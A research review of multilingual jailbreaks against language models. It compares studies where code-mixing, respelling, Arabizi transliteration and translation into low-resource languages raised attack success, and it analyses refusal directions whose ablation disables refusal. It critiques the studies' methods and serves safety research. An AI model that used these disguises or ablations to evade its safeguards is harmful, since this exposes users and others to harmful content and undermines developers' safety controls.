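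Their example changes more than spelling, however. It replaces "discrimination" with a Hindi word, *bhedbhaav*, rather than misspelling it, and also puts several harmless English words into Hindi. They list "speech" among the words that lost influence, but its spelling stayed the same, so its own fragmentation can't explain the loss. Its influence may have depended on the neighboring word "hate", or on the English around it.

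The choice of prompts also favors their conclusion. They analyzed only requests that had succeeded at most a third of the time when code-mixed and at least half the time when respelled, so code-mixing mostly fails in that group by construction. And because the contributions add up to the total push toward refusal, we should expect some loss in any prompt the model no longer refuses, unless the scores are rescaled for each prompt. Attribution can't show that fragmentation caused the loss, only where it occurs.

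### Where a probe trained on English stops working

Aswal and Jaiswal then tested whether Llama still separated harmful requests from harmless ones after the respelling. They had a fine-tuned model rewrite 460 harmless instructions in the same styles. For every layer, they trained a linear probe to tell harmful from harmless English prompts, then applied it unchanged to the respelled prompts, where guessing would be right half the time.

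| Where the probe reads | Accuracy on English | Accuracy on respelled text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input, before the first layer | about 0.99 | about 0.50 |
| Layers 7 to 17 | about 0.99 | about 0.99 |
| Layers 24 to 32 | about 0.99 | about 0.50 |

The first two rows fit the account of how models rebuild words. The English probe fails on the fragments at the input, but by layer 7 the model has combined them into something the probe treats like English. The last row is surprising. Aswal and Jaiswal take layer 17 as a boundary beyond which the model's safety features depend on how the text is written.

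The English probe's failure in layer 24 shows only that the information no longer lies in the direction the probe learned. The information could still be there in another form, which a probe trained on the respelled prompts at the same layer would have tested. The layer test also left out code-mixed text without respelling, so the failure could come entirely from the Hindi.

Late layers separate written forms even in harmless text. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B ordinary Hindi and Arabic sentences in their native scripts and in Latin letters. A probe could barely distinguish native from Latin script in early layers but did so almost perfectly in late ones. Late layers prepare the output, and the model has to select a script before it can write. *RomanLens* (2025) found that before models wrote in some non-Latin scripts, romanized forms of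 the words appeared in their last few layers. The late divergence in the respelled prompts might likewise reflect preparation to reply in mixed Hindi and English.

The probes may not be measuring harmfulness. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained similar probes on several models, including Llama 3.1, and also got about 99% accuracy. They then replaced the harmful content with something harmless but kept the phrasing. For example, a request to make a weapon became a request to make bread. Accuracy fell by 60 to 90 percentage points because the probes still labelled most of these prompts harmful. A simple classifier that only counted words did nearly as well as the probes on the original data.

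Aswal and Jaiswal's probe reached 0.99 on English before the first layer, where the model has not yet combined any words, so vocabulary alone could separate their two sets. The middle-layer result is therefore good evidence that Llama recovers the topic and wording of a respelled request, but weaker evidence that it recognizes the harm.

### Training the later layers to treat both spellings alike

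To test whether the later layers cause the failure, Aswal and Jaiswal froze the model up to layer 17 and trained the rest. One part of the training objective pulled the late activations for a respelled prompt toward those for its English version. The other part, distillation, made the model's predictions match:

penalty = Σ p(token | English) × log [ p(token | English) ÷ p(token | respelled) ]

The sum includes every token the model might write next and is zero when the two sets of predictions are the same. The English predictions came from the original model and stayed fixed.

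The attack success rate on 521 automatically respelled requests fell from 0.46 to 0.22, and relevance barely changed. The original model already refuses most harmful requests in English, and the training copied its English behavior to the respelled text. The model supplied the training examples, so Aswal and Jaiswal did not write any new refusals.

They also tried each part of the objective separately:

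| Training | Attack success rate | Relevance of replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Matching activations only | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Matching predictions only | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| Both | 0.22 | 0.91 |

Matching the activations raised the probe's accuracy again in the late layers, but the model refused hardly any more often and its replies became much less relevant. The drop in the probe's accuracy therefore can't by itself explain why the model stopped refusing. Matching predictions restored both the refusals and the probe's accuracy, which Aswal and Jaiswal take as evidence that the two are linked. However, training a model to give the same output for two inputs could also make its activations just before that output similar, whatever caused the original failure.

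The repair shows that training the later layers is enough to recover many refusals, but it doesn't establish a boundary at layer 17 either. To show that the fault lies in the later layers, one would also have to train the earlier layers alone and find that this didn't help.

### Is the tokenizer the root cause?

Aswal and Jaiswal call tokenization the root cause, which is reasonable in one sense, because without the unusual split the model would receive its familiar token for "hate". Geh and colleagues' result supports them, since a different split weakened refusal even with the spelling unchanged.

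But the model largely recovers the meaning of a respelled request. If its middle layers can do this, the tokens still contain the information needed to refuse. The repair also more than halved the attack's success rate without changing the tokenizer or the first half of the model. Unusual tokens probably trigger the failure, but it probably persists because safety training never taught the model to refuse when it recovers the same meaning from such tokens. If so, a developer could fix much of the problem with broader training, without replacing the tokenizer.

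If fragmentation mattered most, text split into more tokens should jailbreak models more often. Llama-3.1-8B's tokenizer uses about 11 tokens per word, averaged over 11 South Asian languages in their own scripts (*BrahmicTokenizer-131K*, 2026). Romanized text in these languages should then be safer for such models. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) found this in *IndicJR*, where the average jailbreak success rate across 12 models and 12 South Asian languages was 0.76 in native script and 0.42 in romanized text. They attribute the drop in open models partly to tokenization.

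That result is weak support, though. The correlations with measures of tokenization were only about 0.3, which would account for roughly a tenth of the variation. The tasks inside the jailbreaks were also harmless, based on Wikipedia text. Models had to state their decision in a fixed format, and the scoring counted malformed replies as abstentions, so a model that was merely confused by romanized text would have looked safer. Aswal and Jaiswal didn't compare respellings that break up a sensitive word with equally odd ones that leave it in one piece, which would be a more direct test.

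### When code-mixing alone lowers the weight of sensitive words

Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*, disagree with Aswal and Jaiswal about ordinary code-mixing. They mixed English with ten other languages, keeping about 40% of the text in English and using standard spelling. On requests widely considered harmful, the average success rate rose from 18% to 72% against Mistral-7B and from 28% to 49% against Llama-3.1-8B.

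They also used integrated gradients, and found that sensitive words lost influence even when they were not respelled. In one example with Mistral, "destruction" scored 0.92 in the English prompt, while its Hindi counterpart *nuksan* scored 0.33 in the mixed Hindi-English prompt. The score of "immigrants" also fell, from 0.87 to 0.41, although the word was in English in both prompts, so translation might explain the first drop but not the second. Only the English prompt mentioned waste, so some of the change may come from the different content.

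To compare many prompts, Banerjee and colleagues ranked the words in each by influence and scored each word as 1 divided by its rank, so the most influential word scores 1 and the fourth scores 0.25. The scores of sensitive words fell most in requests that the model handled safely in English but answered harmfully in the mixed version. They changed little in requests where the outcome was the same in both versions.

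Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the two teams chose their prompts. Banerjee and colleagues found the loss in prompts for which code-mixing had succeeded, while Aswal and Jaiswal found no such loss in prompts for which it had mostly failed. Both could be right if code-mixing weakens the sensitive words in some prompts but not in others.

The scores also measure slightly different things. Aswal and Jaiswal measured influence on a refusal in every version, while Banerjee and colleagues measured influence on the model's actual reply, which was safe in English and harmful in the mixed version. A sensitive word could have less influence on the harmful reply than on the safe one, yet still push the model toward refusal as strongly as it did in English.

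Banerjee and colleagues' next experiment is harder to reconcile with the idea that hiding the sensitive words defeats refusal. They translated only the most toxic word in an English request and asked Mistral to reply in the mixed language. For Bengali, the success rate was 28%, compared with 64% when the whole request was code-mixed, and translating a second toxic word lowered it to 18%. Translating less toxic words instead gave an average success rate of about 65% across the ten languages, close to the 72% for full mixing. They conclude that the words around a toxic term matter more for refusal than the term itself. Most of the surrounding words in Aswal and Jaiswal's prompts were already in Hindi before the respelling, which may be why changing a few key words could still make a difference.

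### Arabic in Latin letters, 2024

An earlier study looked at transliteration without respelling or language mixing. Al Ghanim, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking LLMs with Arabic Transliteration and Arabizi*, translated 520 harmful requests into Arabic and rewrote them letter by letter in Latin characters. One version used accented letters, as language learners do. The others imitated Arabizi, the informal spelling of text messages, in which numerals can stand for sounds that English lacks. The Arabic for "sweet" becomes *ḥlū* in the first system and *7lw* in Arabizi. They read and classified the replies by hand. These are the results for the 2023 version of GPT-4, with a last column that leaves out the unclear replies:

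| Form of Arabic | Refused | Translated or misunderstood | Unsafe | Unsafe, out of refused and unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arabic script | 95.2% | 2.3% | 2.5% | 3% |
| Arabizi with numerals | 17.1% | 79.4% | 3.5% | 17% |
| Arabizi without numerals | 32.3% | 57.5% | 10.2% | 24% |
| Accented Latin letters | 35.8% | 52.1% | 12.1% | 25% |

Transliteration made GPT-4 much less likely to refuse, but the model mostly misunderstood or translated the requests it no longer refused instead of giving harmful answers. Claude 3 Sonnet gave unsafe answers to fewer than 5% of requests in every form. The letter-by-letter conversion probably added to the confusion, because Arabic script usually omits short vowels and the conversion didn't restore them. People who write Arabizi would include many of those vowels.

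Al Ghanim and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to connect certain strings of letters with certain replies. When they asked Claude in transliterated Arabic for a blog post encouraging friendship and love, it objected that it could not reproduce copyrighted material, but it did not do so in English or in Arabic script. At least 14% of Claude's refusals of harmful transliterated requests also cited copyright. Some refusals of unusually spelled requests may therefore have little to do with what the user asked, and a count of refusals would overstate how well the model recognizes harm.

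Aswal and Jaiswal describe a model that reads the disguised request correctly but fails to refuse it, whereas Al Ghanim and colleagues think GPT-4 sometimes converted the letters into the wrong Arabic words and answered unsafely as a result. The difference is plausible because Hindi–English prompts with a few respelled words are much easier to read than Arabic without its short vowels.

When a system prompt told GPT-4 to convert the request to standard Arabic and translate it into English before answering, unsafe replies to the accented version fell from 12.1% to 0.8%, and refusals rose from 36% to 83%. The prompt also told the model to work out the meaning from the sounds of the language and the surrounding words. Without that instruction, the unsafe rate was 1.2%, so most of the improvement seems to come from converting the text first.

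## Translation, code-switching and transliteration compared

Yong and colleagues tested translation, Al Ghanim and colleagues tested transliteration, and Banerjee and colleagues tested code-mixing. We can't use their success rates to determine which change weakens refusal most, because each team used its own requests, models and judge. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) applied all three changes and a fourth to the same set of requests.

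### The same 385 requests, changed four ways

The requests come from AdvBench, a widely used English set of harmful prompts. For each one, GPT-5.4 wrote a harmless counterpart by replacing the harmful phrase, and human reviewers checked that the length and sentence structure stayed the same. Ifebi and colleagues then changed every pair in 18 languages, which they sorted into four levels by the amount of training text available. The top level includes English, French and Chinese, the second includes Arabic and Korean, and the third includes Hindi and Swahili. The lowest consists of Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese.

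Plain translation puts the whole request through Google Translate. "Translationese" translates the request into the other language, back into English and into the other language again, to exaggerate the habits of machine translation. Transliteration rewrites the translated request in Latin letters for most languages, but in Cyrillic for French and Spanish. Code-switching translates only the words that differ between the harmful request and its twin, and leaves the rest in English.

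This differs somewhat from how bilingual people switch languages. In a harmless example the paper prints, the phrase "encouraging peace and support toward" becomes a string of Japanese words inside an English sentence. The words keep their English order, although Japanese puts a verb after its object.

The prompts went to Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Cohere's multilingual Aya Expanse, three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A translator put any non-English replies into English, and then a judge model, WildGuard, classified each reply as a refusal or not.

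### Success by resource level and by script

Plain translation worked better in languages with less text. Against Llama, the average success rate rose from about 8% at the highest resource level to over 70% across the two lowest. It reached 97% in Zulu, 98% in Scottish Gaelic and 100% in Yoruba. At the lowest level, the rate averaged about 55% against Qwen and 35% against Aya. Resource level is only a rough guide, since Swahili, a third-level language, had a 95% success rate against Aya.

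The results for transliteration depended on the script that a language normally uses:

| Language and usual script | Model | Translation | Transliteration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Korean, Hangul | Aya | 14% | 98% |
| Hindi, Devanagari | Llama | 15% | 99% |
| Yoruba, Latin | Qwen | 75% | 0% |
| Scottish Gaelic, Latin | Qwen | 90% | 0% |

The success rate of code-switching varied least between resource levels. Even in the lowest-resource languages, it worked against Aya on 42% of requests in Guaraní and 62% in Yoruba and Zulu, and against Llama on 46% to 85% in the same languages. Ifebi and colleagues suggest that code-switching interferes with how the model identifies the language, but they have not tested this directly. A simpler explanation may be that most of a code-switched request is still in English, so a model's weakness in the other language affects only a few words.

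They also call code-switching the strongest change at the lowest level. That may be true for Aya, but against Llama, plain translation did better than code-switching in Yoruba (100% vs. 82%) and Zulu (97% vs. 85%).

The paper reports a sharp break between the second and third levels, where Llama goes from 75% "refuse" to 31%. These figures seem to count conditions rather than replies, since four languages and four changes make 16 conditions, and 12 and 5 out of 16 give those percentages. If so, a gradual rise in success could look like a sudden break, because a condition changes category as soon as it crosses some cut-off. The paper also puts Aya at 95% "comply" for the lowest level, or 19 conditions out of 20, which conflicts with its own results showing that transliterated Yoruba and Scottish Gaelic both scored 0% against Aya.

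### Every reply that isn't a refusal counts

Ifebi and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever WildGuard did not classify the reply as a refusal, so the success rate included replies that translated the request, asked what it meant or answered a different question. This matters most for transliteration, because GPT-4 mostly misunderstood or translated Al Ghanim and colleagues' romanized requests, and models of 8 billion parameters probably understand such text no better. The 98% and 99% in the table are therefore rates of non-refusal, and the share of harmful answers could be much lower.

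A filter removed incoherent replies, but it checked little more than their language and length, so a fluent English reply asking the user to clarify would pass. The filter identified languages with langdetect, and none of the five lowest-resource languages is among the 55 that *langdetect*'s PyPI page lists as supported. The program should therefore have misidentified a reply in Yoruba, and the filter should have removed it. Yet nearly every reply passed in every condition. Either the models answered these requests almost entirely in English, or the filter didn't work as the paper describes.

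WildGuard's labels matched human judgments on every reply in a spot check. This suggests that it can detect refusals, but it doesn't show that the replies that weren't refusals were harmful.

Romanizing Hindi greatly raised jailbreak success in *Minionese*, while romanizing South Asian languages lowered it in *IndicJR*. The difference may come from the scoring rules, which made a confused model look less safe in *Minionese* but safer in *IndicJR*.

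The same doubt applies to translationese. The extra round of translation raised the success rate from 14% to 51% in Korean against Aya, and from 15% to 48% in Hindi against Llama. Ifebi and colleagues think the rephrased requests sound more natural and so hide the harm better. Extra translation could also blur the request until the model answers something harmless, and that answer would still count as a success. In the French example they print, the second pass into French only drops a preposition, so it is hard to see why the effect was so large.

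### Zero percent for text that should not have changed

Yoruba and Scottish Gaelic already use Latin letters, so transliterating them into Latin letters should barely change the text. The models also ran at temperature 0, where the same text gets nearly the same reply each time. Transliterated prompts should therefore have scored about the same against Qwen as translated ones, about 75% in Yoruba and 90% in Scottish Gaelic, but they scored 0% in both languages.

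Ifebi and colleagues take this as evidence that script determines whether transliteration works, and say that Qwen rejects romanized Yoruba and Gaelic more firmly than English. But both languages are already written in the Latin alphabet, so there was nothing to romanize. An error in preparing or recording the prompts seems more likely. If the software used the English original when it found nothing to convert, Qwen would have refused as it does in English. If the software returned no text, the zeros could be missing data. It might also have stripped accents, which would damage Yoruba, where marks on the letters distinguish many words. Gaelic has far fewer accents, so losing them is unlikely to explain its drop from 90% to 0%.

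*Minionese* gives examples of transliteration only for Chinese and French, so it doesn't show what Qwen received in Yoruba or Gaelic. The prompt files would show this, but the paper and its conference listing give different addresses for the code.

The problem seems to extend beyond these two languages. French also scored 0%, although the procedure changes its script to Cyrillic. If the models had struggled to read Cyrillic French, at least a few of their replies would not have been refusals. The paper also reports that transliterated Yoruba is 38 points below English on Qwen and Scottish Gaelic 44 points below, but two languages that both score 0% must be equally far below the same English baseline. Russian is 48 points below English even though romanizing it changes its script, an exception to the pattern Ifebi and colleagues describe.

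The transliteration result is more credible for Korean, Hindi, Chinese and Arabic, where transliteration changed the text and refusals dropped sharply. But the size of that drop is uncertain until someone checks the replies for harmful content.

### Mixing up to ten languages, 2024

*Minionese* code-switches between English and one other language at a time. Two studies from 2024 mixed more. Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024), in *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, started from 315 harmful requests that human translators had already put into nine other languages. They gave GPT-4o all ten versions of each request and had it weave them into a single text, which contained about eight languages on average. English made up about a fifth of the tokens. GPT-4o then judged separately whether each reply was unsafe, whether it contained a refusal and whether it showed that the model had understood. These are the results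 for four of the ten models they tested:

| Model | Unsafe, English | Unsafe, Javanese | Unsafe, mixed | Refused, mixed | Understood, mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.4% | 19.0% | 29.5% | 52.7% | 65.4% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7% | 21.0% | 26.0% | 54.2% | 67.2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.3% | 8.9% | 3.2% | 67.0% | 80.3% |
| Qwen 1.5 (7B) | 20.5% | 41.1% | 46.7% | 52.1% | 85.1% |

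Attacks that mixed languages worked better than English ones on every model, but on GPT-4o and Qwen they outperformed Javanese alone by only 5 or 6 points. Much of their effect may therefore come from simply including low-resource languages. Claude was more vulnerable to Javanese alone and Korean alone (13.4%) than to the mixture. Yoo and colleagues suspect that Anthropic had trained Claude on many of these requests, which came mostly from the company's public data.

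According to the paper's summary, mixing languages produces 46.7% more successful attacks than using English, but the relative increase in its main table is between 91% and 150% for each of the six models shown. The 46.7% figure matches the attack success rate against Qwen on the mixed requests.

Refusals fell much more than unsafe answers rose. GPT-4o responded to 46% of the mixed requests without refusing, but gave unsafe answers to 26% of all mixed requests. Under the scoring rule in *Minionese*, the attack's success rate would have been nearly twice as high.

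Yoo and colleagues also had a language model do the initial translation. GPT-4o then understood 87% of the mixed requests, up from 67%, but its rate of unsafe answers fell slightly, to 23.5%, because it refused more often. The researchers think the human translators had used slang that obscured the intent, while the machine translations were more direct.

Song, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Blending*, mixed languages more crudely, translating each word of 120 harmful questions into a language chosen at random from a small set. They kept the result if its translation back into English stayed close to the original, and they told the model to reply in the same mixture. GPT-4o gave unsafe replies to none of the questions in English and to at most 5.8% in any of the other 11 languages tested alone. Its rate for mixtures ranged from 4.2% to 40.3% and averaged above 22%.

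This attack mixes languages in the question and also demands a mixed-language reply. Song and colleagues tested the two parts separately and report that both mattered. Similarly, GPT-4 was most vulnerable to Base64 when both the request and the reply were encoded. Llama 3 8B, which replied only in English whatever the instruction, gave fewer unsafe replies than most of the other models.

The two studies disagree about how many languages work best. Yoo and colleagues found that success kept rising from two languages to ten. Song and colleagues tried two to six and chose four, because GPT-3.5 sometimes translated the question instead of answering it when the mixture had more than five. They translated words at random, which probably makes a text unreadable with fewer languages than having GPT-4o write the mixture, as Yoo and colleagues did. The evidence for four is also weak, because the best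 number against GPT-4o was three, four or five depending on the set of languages, and it led the next best by only three or four questions.

Mixtures of languages from different families succeeded more often against GPT-4o (27% to 31%) than mixtures from a single family (8% to 18%). Song and colleagues also report more success with languages that have little text, but that comparison is less reliable because they put Swedish and Ukrainian in the group with the least, although both have plenty online.

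Their judge was Perspective API, which Google built to detect toxic comments rather than to recognize useful harmful instructions. The choice of judge and questions can matter as much as the disguise. Both teams used the same version of GPT-4o, yet its unsafe rate in plain English was 13.7% in one study and 0% in the other. That difference is larger than the 12 points that mixing languages added in Yoo and colleagues' test.

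### Which part of the request is in another language

Neither of these studies controlled which words were foreign. Zhou, Yao and colleagues did so in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (October 2026). They divided each harmful request into what the user wants the model to produce and the harmful activity it concerns. In a harmless sentence such as "Write a guide that explains how to bake bread", the first part is "Write a guide" and the second is "bake bread". Each part could be in English, Spanish or Chinese, which gave nine versions of each request, and the words between the parts stayed in English. One version of the bread sentence would begin "Escribe una guía" and continue in English, and another would end in "hornear pan".

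Of 300 sampled requests, 190 passed automatic checks in all nine versions. The checks removed every request about copyright and nearly all those about chemical and biological harm, so the results don't cover these subjects. A judge model scored each reply for refusal and, separately, for whether it gave practical help with the harmful activity. These are the unsafe rates when the foreign language was Spanish:

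| Model | All English | Only the opening in Spanish | Only the harmful activity in Spanish | Both in Spanish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.2% | 3.7% | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek | 2.1% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 11.1% | 11.6% | 22.6% | 21.6% |

Translating the harmful activity generally weakened safety more than translating the opening. Refusals followed the same pattern in Spanish, where Gemini and DeepSeek each refused 5.3 percentage points less often when the harmful activity was translated instead of the opening, and Mistral refused 13.7 points less often. GPT-5.4-mini refused at least 97% of requests in every version. In Chinese, the difference was 5.3 points for Gemini and under 3 points for the other three models.

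After correction for the number of comparisons, only the difference in Mistral's refusals between the two Spanish conditions is clearly distinguishable from chance. Of its 190 requests, 28 were refused only with the Spanish opening and 2 only with the Spanish activity. Zhou and colleagues added Mistral after seeing the first results, so they call this finding exploratory. Their labels are fairly reliable, since the main judge agreed with a human reference about refusal on 182 of 185 sampled replies and about unsafe content on 178.

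Misreading doesn't seem to explain the pattern. When Zhou and colleagues asked Gemini to restate each request, it recovered both parts correctly for 70% of the prompts. Among requests it could restate in both versions, refusal rates still differed by 4.6 points in Spanish and 6.0 in Chinese.

The description of the harmful activity is longer than the opening, averaging 14 characters in Chinese compared with 6, so the study doesn't show whether the position of the foreign text matters or only its amount. Zhou and colleagues conclude that evaluators should record both which part was translated and how long it is.

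Their rates give some evidence against the simplest version of each explanation. Translating both parts into Spanish gave unsafe rates within about a point of those from translating the harmful activity alone, although it should have more effect if only the amount of translated text mattered. Putting just the opening into Chinese raised Mistral's unsafe rate from 11.1% to 18.9%, almost as much as translating the activity (19.5%). That increase would not be expected if only the harmful activity mattered.

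The number of languages made little difference here. Some versions put one part in Spanish and the other in Chinese, and others put both parts in the same foreign language. The average unsafe rates were 10.6% for both kinds with Gemini, 7.6% and 7.4% with DeepSeek, and 21.9% and 22.7% with Mistral. The increase that Yoo and colleagues found with more languages may therefore depend on adding low-resource languages or breaking up the sentence more finely.

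Banerjee and colleagues seemed to find the opposite about position, since translating the most toxic word into Bengali had less effect than translating the words around it. But Zhou and colleagues translated a whole phrase, including the ordinary words beside the toxic one, so their result is compatible with the idea that a model relies on the whole phrase to recognize harm.

### A 3% result and a 40% result

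A 2023 study of ChatGPT found that only 3.21% of mixed-language questions worked as jailbreaks. GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT that year, gave unsafe replies to 29.5% of the mixed-language requests in Yoo and colleagues' study and to 30% to 67% of those in Song and colleagues' study, depending on the mixture.

Part of the difference could come from how each study counts confused replies. Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* gives them their own category. Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model, gave confused replies to about 30% of code-mixed harmful requests. A judge that chose only between safe and unsafe would have rated 96% of the model's replies safe. If every reply except a refusal counted as a successful attack, the success rate could be about 34% instead of 4%.

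The choice of languages probably matters too. Unsafe rates can be low when all the languages have plenty of training text. Gemini's rate was between 3.7% and 11.6% for partly translated requests in English, Spanish and Chinese, and GPT-4o's was 4.2% when Song and colleagues mixed English with Chinese. GPT-4o's rates were highest for mixtures of less common or unrelated languages.

Language choice can't be the whole explanation, however, because the same English–Chinese mixture drew unsafe replies from GPT-3.5 on 30% of questions. Song and colleagues had also told the model to reply in mixed language, and GPT-3.5 had weaker safety training than GPT-4o. To separate these causes, a study would have to send the same mixed questions to one model with and without that instruction, and count confused replies separately from harmful ones.

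## How harmful content is recognised and refusal triggered across languages

A model that answers a harmful request may have failed to recognize the harm, or it may have recognized it and answered anyway. Fixing the first problem probably requires the model to learn more about the language, while a small adjustment might be enough to fix the second. Researchers look at the model's activations to tell the two apart.

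### Recognizing harm and reaching the threshold

Most of this work builds on Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each of 13 open chat models, recorded the activations just after the instruction, and subtracted one average from the other:

r = average activation for harmful requests − average activation for harmless requests

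This is called a difference in means. Like an activation, r is a long list of numbers, and it points from the harmless requests toward the harmful ones. Arditi and colleagues calculated a candidate r for every layer and each of the fixed markers that follow the user's message. They chose the candidate that worked best for switching refusal on and off as the model's refusal direction.

Removing the part of every activation that lay along r largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Adding r made them refuse harmless requests too. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. These interventions are stronger evidence that r affects refusal than a probe would be, because a probe can show only that some information is present.

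Ifebi and colleagues, whose *Minionese* benchmark also includes an analysis of activations, describe refusal as a threshold rule:

refuse if r̂ · h > τ

Here h is the activation, r̂ is r scaled to length 1, and r̂ · h measures how far h extends along the refusal direction. The model refuses when that distance is greater than the threshold τ.

On this account, refusing takes two steps. The model first represents the request as harmful, which adds a harm signal to the activations. That signal must then push the activations far enough along the refusal direction:

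push toward refusal = length of the harm signal × cosine of its angle to r

Suppose the harm signal has length 1 and the model refuses when the push is greater than 0.5. At an angle of 50 degrees the push is 0.64, so the model refuses. At 85 degrees the push is only 0.09, so the model answers, although a probe could detect the harm equally well in both cases. The signal at 85 degrees would have to be almost six times as long to cause a refusal. At 50 degrees, a signal half as long would give a push of 0.32, which is also too small to cause a refusal.

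Treating refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 sets of refusals and found that they differed. Safety refusals were more similar to one another than to refusals of tasks that the model couldn't do or that the user hadn't fully specified. But steering the model along any of these directions had much the same effect. It refused more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones.

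### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

The harmful requests in Arditi and colleagues' data were also the ones the models refused, so a difference in means can't show whether r represents harm, refusal or both. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful. Pushing them along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the model's judgment of whether the instruction was harmful. A model could also judge a request harmless and still refuse it.

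The harmfulness and refusal signals are clearest at different points in the text. Zhao and colleagues took the harmfulness direction from the end of the user's instruction and the refusal direction from the markers after it. Measuring at only one of these positions may therefore miss one of the signals.

Jailbreaks can weaken the harmfulness signal, the refusal signal, or both. *HARC* (2026) compared three attacks in English. DAN, a role-play attack, lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. PAIR, which uses another model to reword the request, did roughly the reverse. CodeAttack, which puts the request inside a programming task, lowered both, so its prompts looked much like harmless ones. Under DAN and PAIR, both signals returned strongly once the model began to reply, but by then it was already complying. CodeAttack is the closest of the three to an encoding, and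 its result suggests that unusual formats can hide the harm as well as weaken refusal.

### One direction in 14 languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested whether the refusal direction is the same outside English. They translated Arditi and colleagues' data into 13 languages to make the PolyRefuse dataset, then removed the English direction while models answered 572 harmful requests in each language. Compliance rose substantially in all of them. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, generally raising compliance to around 90% or more in every language.

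Adding the English direction had the opposite effect. Gemma 2 then complied with no harmful requests in most languages. Yoruba was the exception, with compliance falling only from 58% to 28%. Each model seems to use one refusal mechanism across languages, which Yoruba requests don't trigger well.

Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining jailbreaks to poor separation between harmful and harmless requests. They measured this with a silhouette score, which is near 1 when two groups are compact and far apart, and near 0 when they overlap. For Llama 3.1, the score was 0.50 in English, 0.22 in German, 0.24 in Thai and 0.23 in Chinese. The harmful requests that the model answered lay between the harmless ones and those it refused. Moving them toward the refused group made the model refuse nearly all of them.

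But Yoruba doesn't fit this explanation. Its silhouette score in Llama was 0.32, higher than German's, although the model complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Yoruba also scored higher than German in Qwen2.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba requests form a compact group, which raises the score even though the two groups are not far apart. The score also doesn't measure where the groups lie relative to the refusal threshold. If both lie well below it, the model could separate them perfectly and still comply with every request.

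### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only language in PolyRefuse with very little text online, and Anastasiia Ivanova later repeated the tests with three more in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* The table shows how often Qwen2.5-14B complied with harmful requests in each language after Ivanova removed a refusal direction taken from the language on the left.

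| Direction removed | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

The model already complied with most requests in Bashkir and Tajik, so there was little room for an increase. Ivanova therefore calculated how much of that room each intervention used up:

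effect = (compliance after − compliance before) ÷ (1 − compliance before)

Removing the English refusal direction raised compliance in Tajik by only 7 points, but this was 89% of the possible increase. The few refusals in Bashkir and Tajik therefore seem to depend on the same direction as refusals in English.

Directions taken from Bashkir and Tajik had no such effect on their own languages, and removing the Bashkir direction lowered compliance in Bashkir. But removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 25% to 72%, which is 63% of the possible increase, and in English from 5% to 33%. Ivanova's conclusion that the Bashkir and Tajik directions are too weak or noisy to reliably change refusal in any language is therefore too strong for Tajik.

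The method may partly explain why the directions are noisy. Wang and colleagues' procedure, which Ivanova repeated, drops harmful training requests if the model's first word is unlikely to begin a refusal. In a language where the model complies with about 90% of harmful requests, few examples may be left to average.

Adding the English direction reduced compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik, compared with 25% to 1% in Belarusian. The shared mechanism can therefore produce many refusals in these languages when activated directly. This also makes the translations less of a concern, though Ivanova checked them by knowing Russian, Turkish and Farsi, not the languages themselves, and was least sure of the Bashkir.

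### A signal that is present but too low

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (June 2026) provides the main evidence that models detect harmful requests in low-resource languages but fail to refuse them. Aziz, Hanif and Koto extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages. They averaged the activations for harmful and harmless requests separately over ten high-resource languages and took the difference between the two averages as a harmfulness direction. They then scored requests in other languages by how far their activations extended along that direction.

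The AUC, which is the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, was above 0.85 in most languages and far above the 0.5 expected from guessing in all of them. Yet the average refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 88% in high-resource languages to 44% in the six languages with the least text. Harmful requests in those six still scored higher than harmless ones, but lower than harmful requests in high-resource languages. Under the threshold rule, fewer of them would score high enough to trigger a refusal.

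Aziz and colleagues added the direction in increasing amounts. This restored refusals in many low-resource settings, but required larger amounts than in high-resource languages. They then built a classifier to decide when to add the direction, adjusted with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each language. The classifier had missed 94% of the harmful requests that Gemma still answered. It had flagged 68% of those that Qwen still answered, so Qwen complied with these even with the direction added. A low score therefore can't fully explain Qwen's failures to refuse, unless the amount added was too small.

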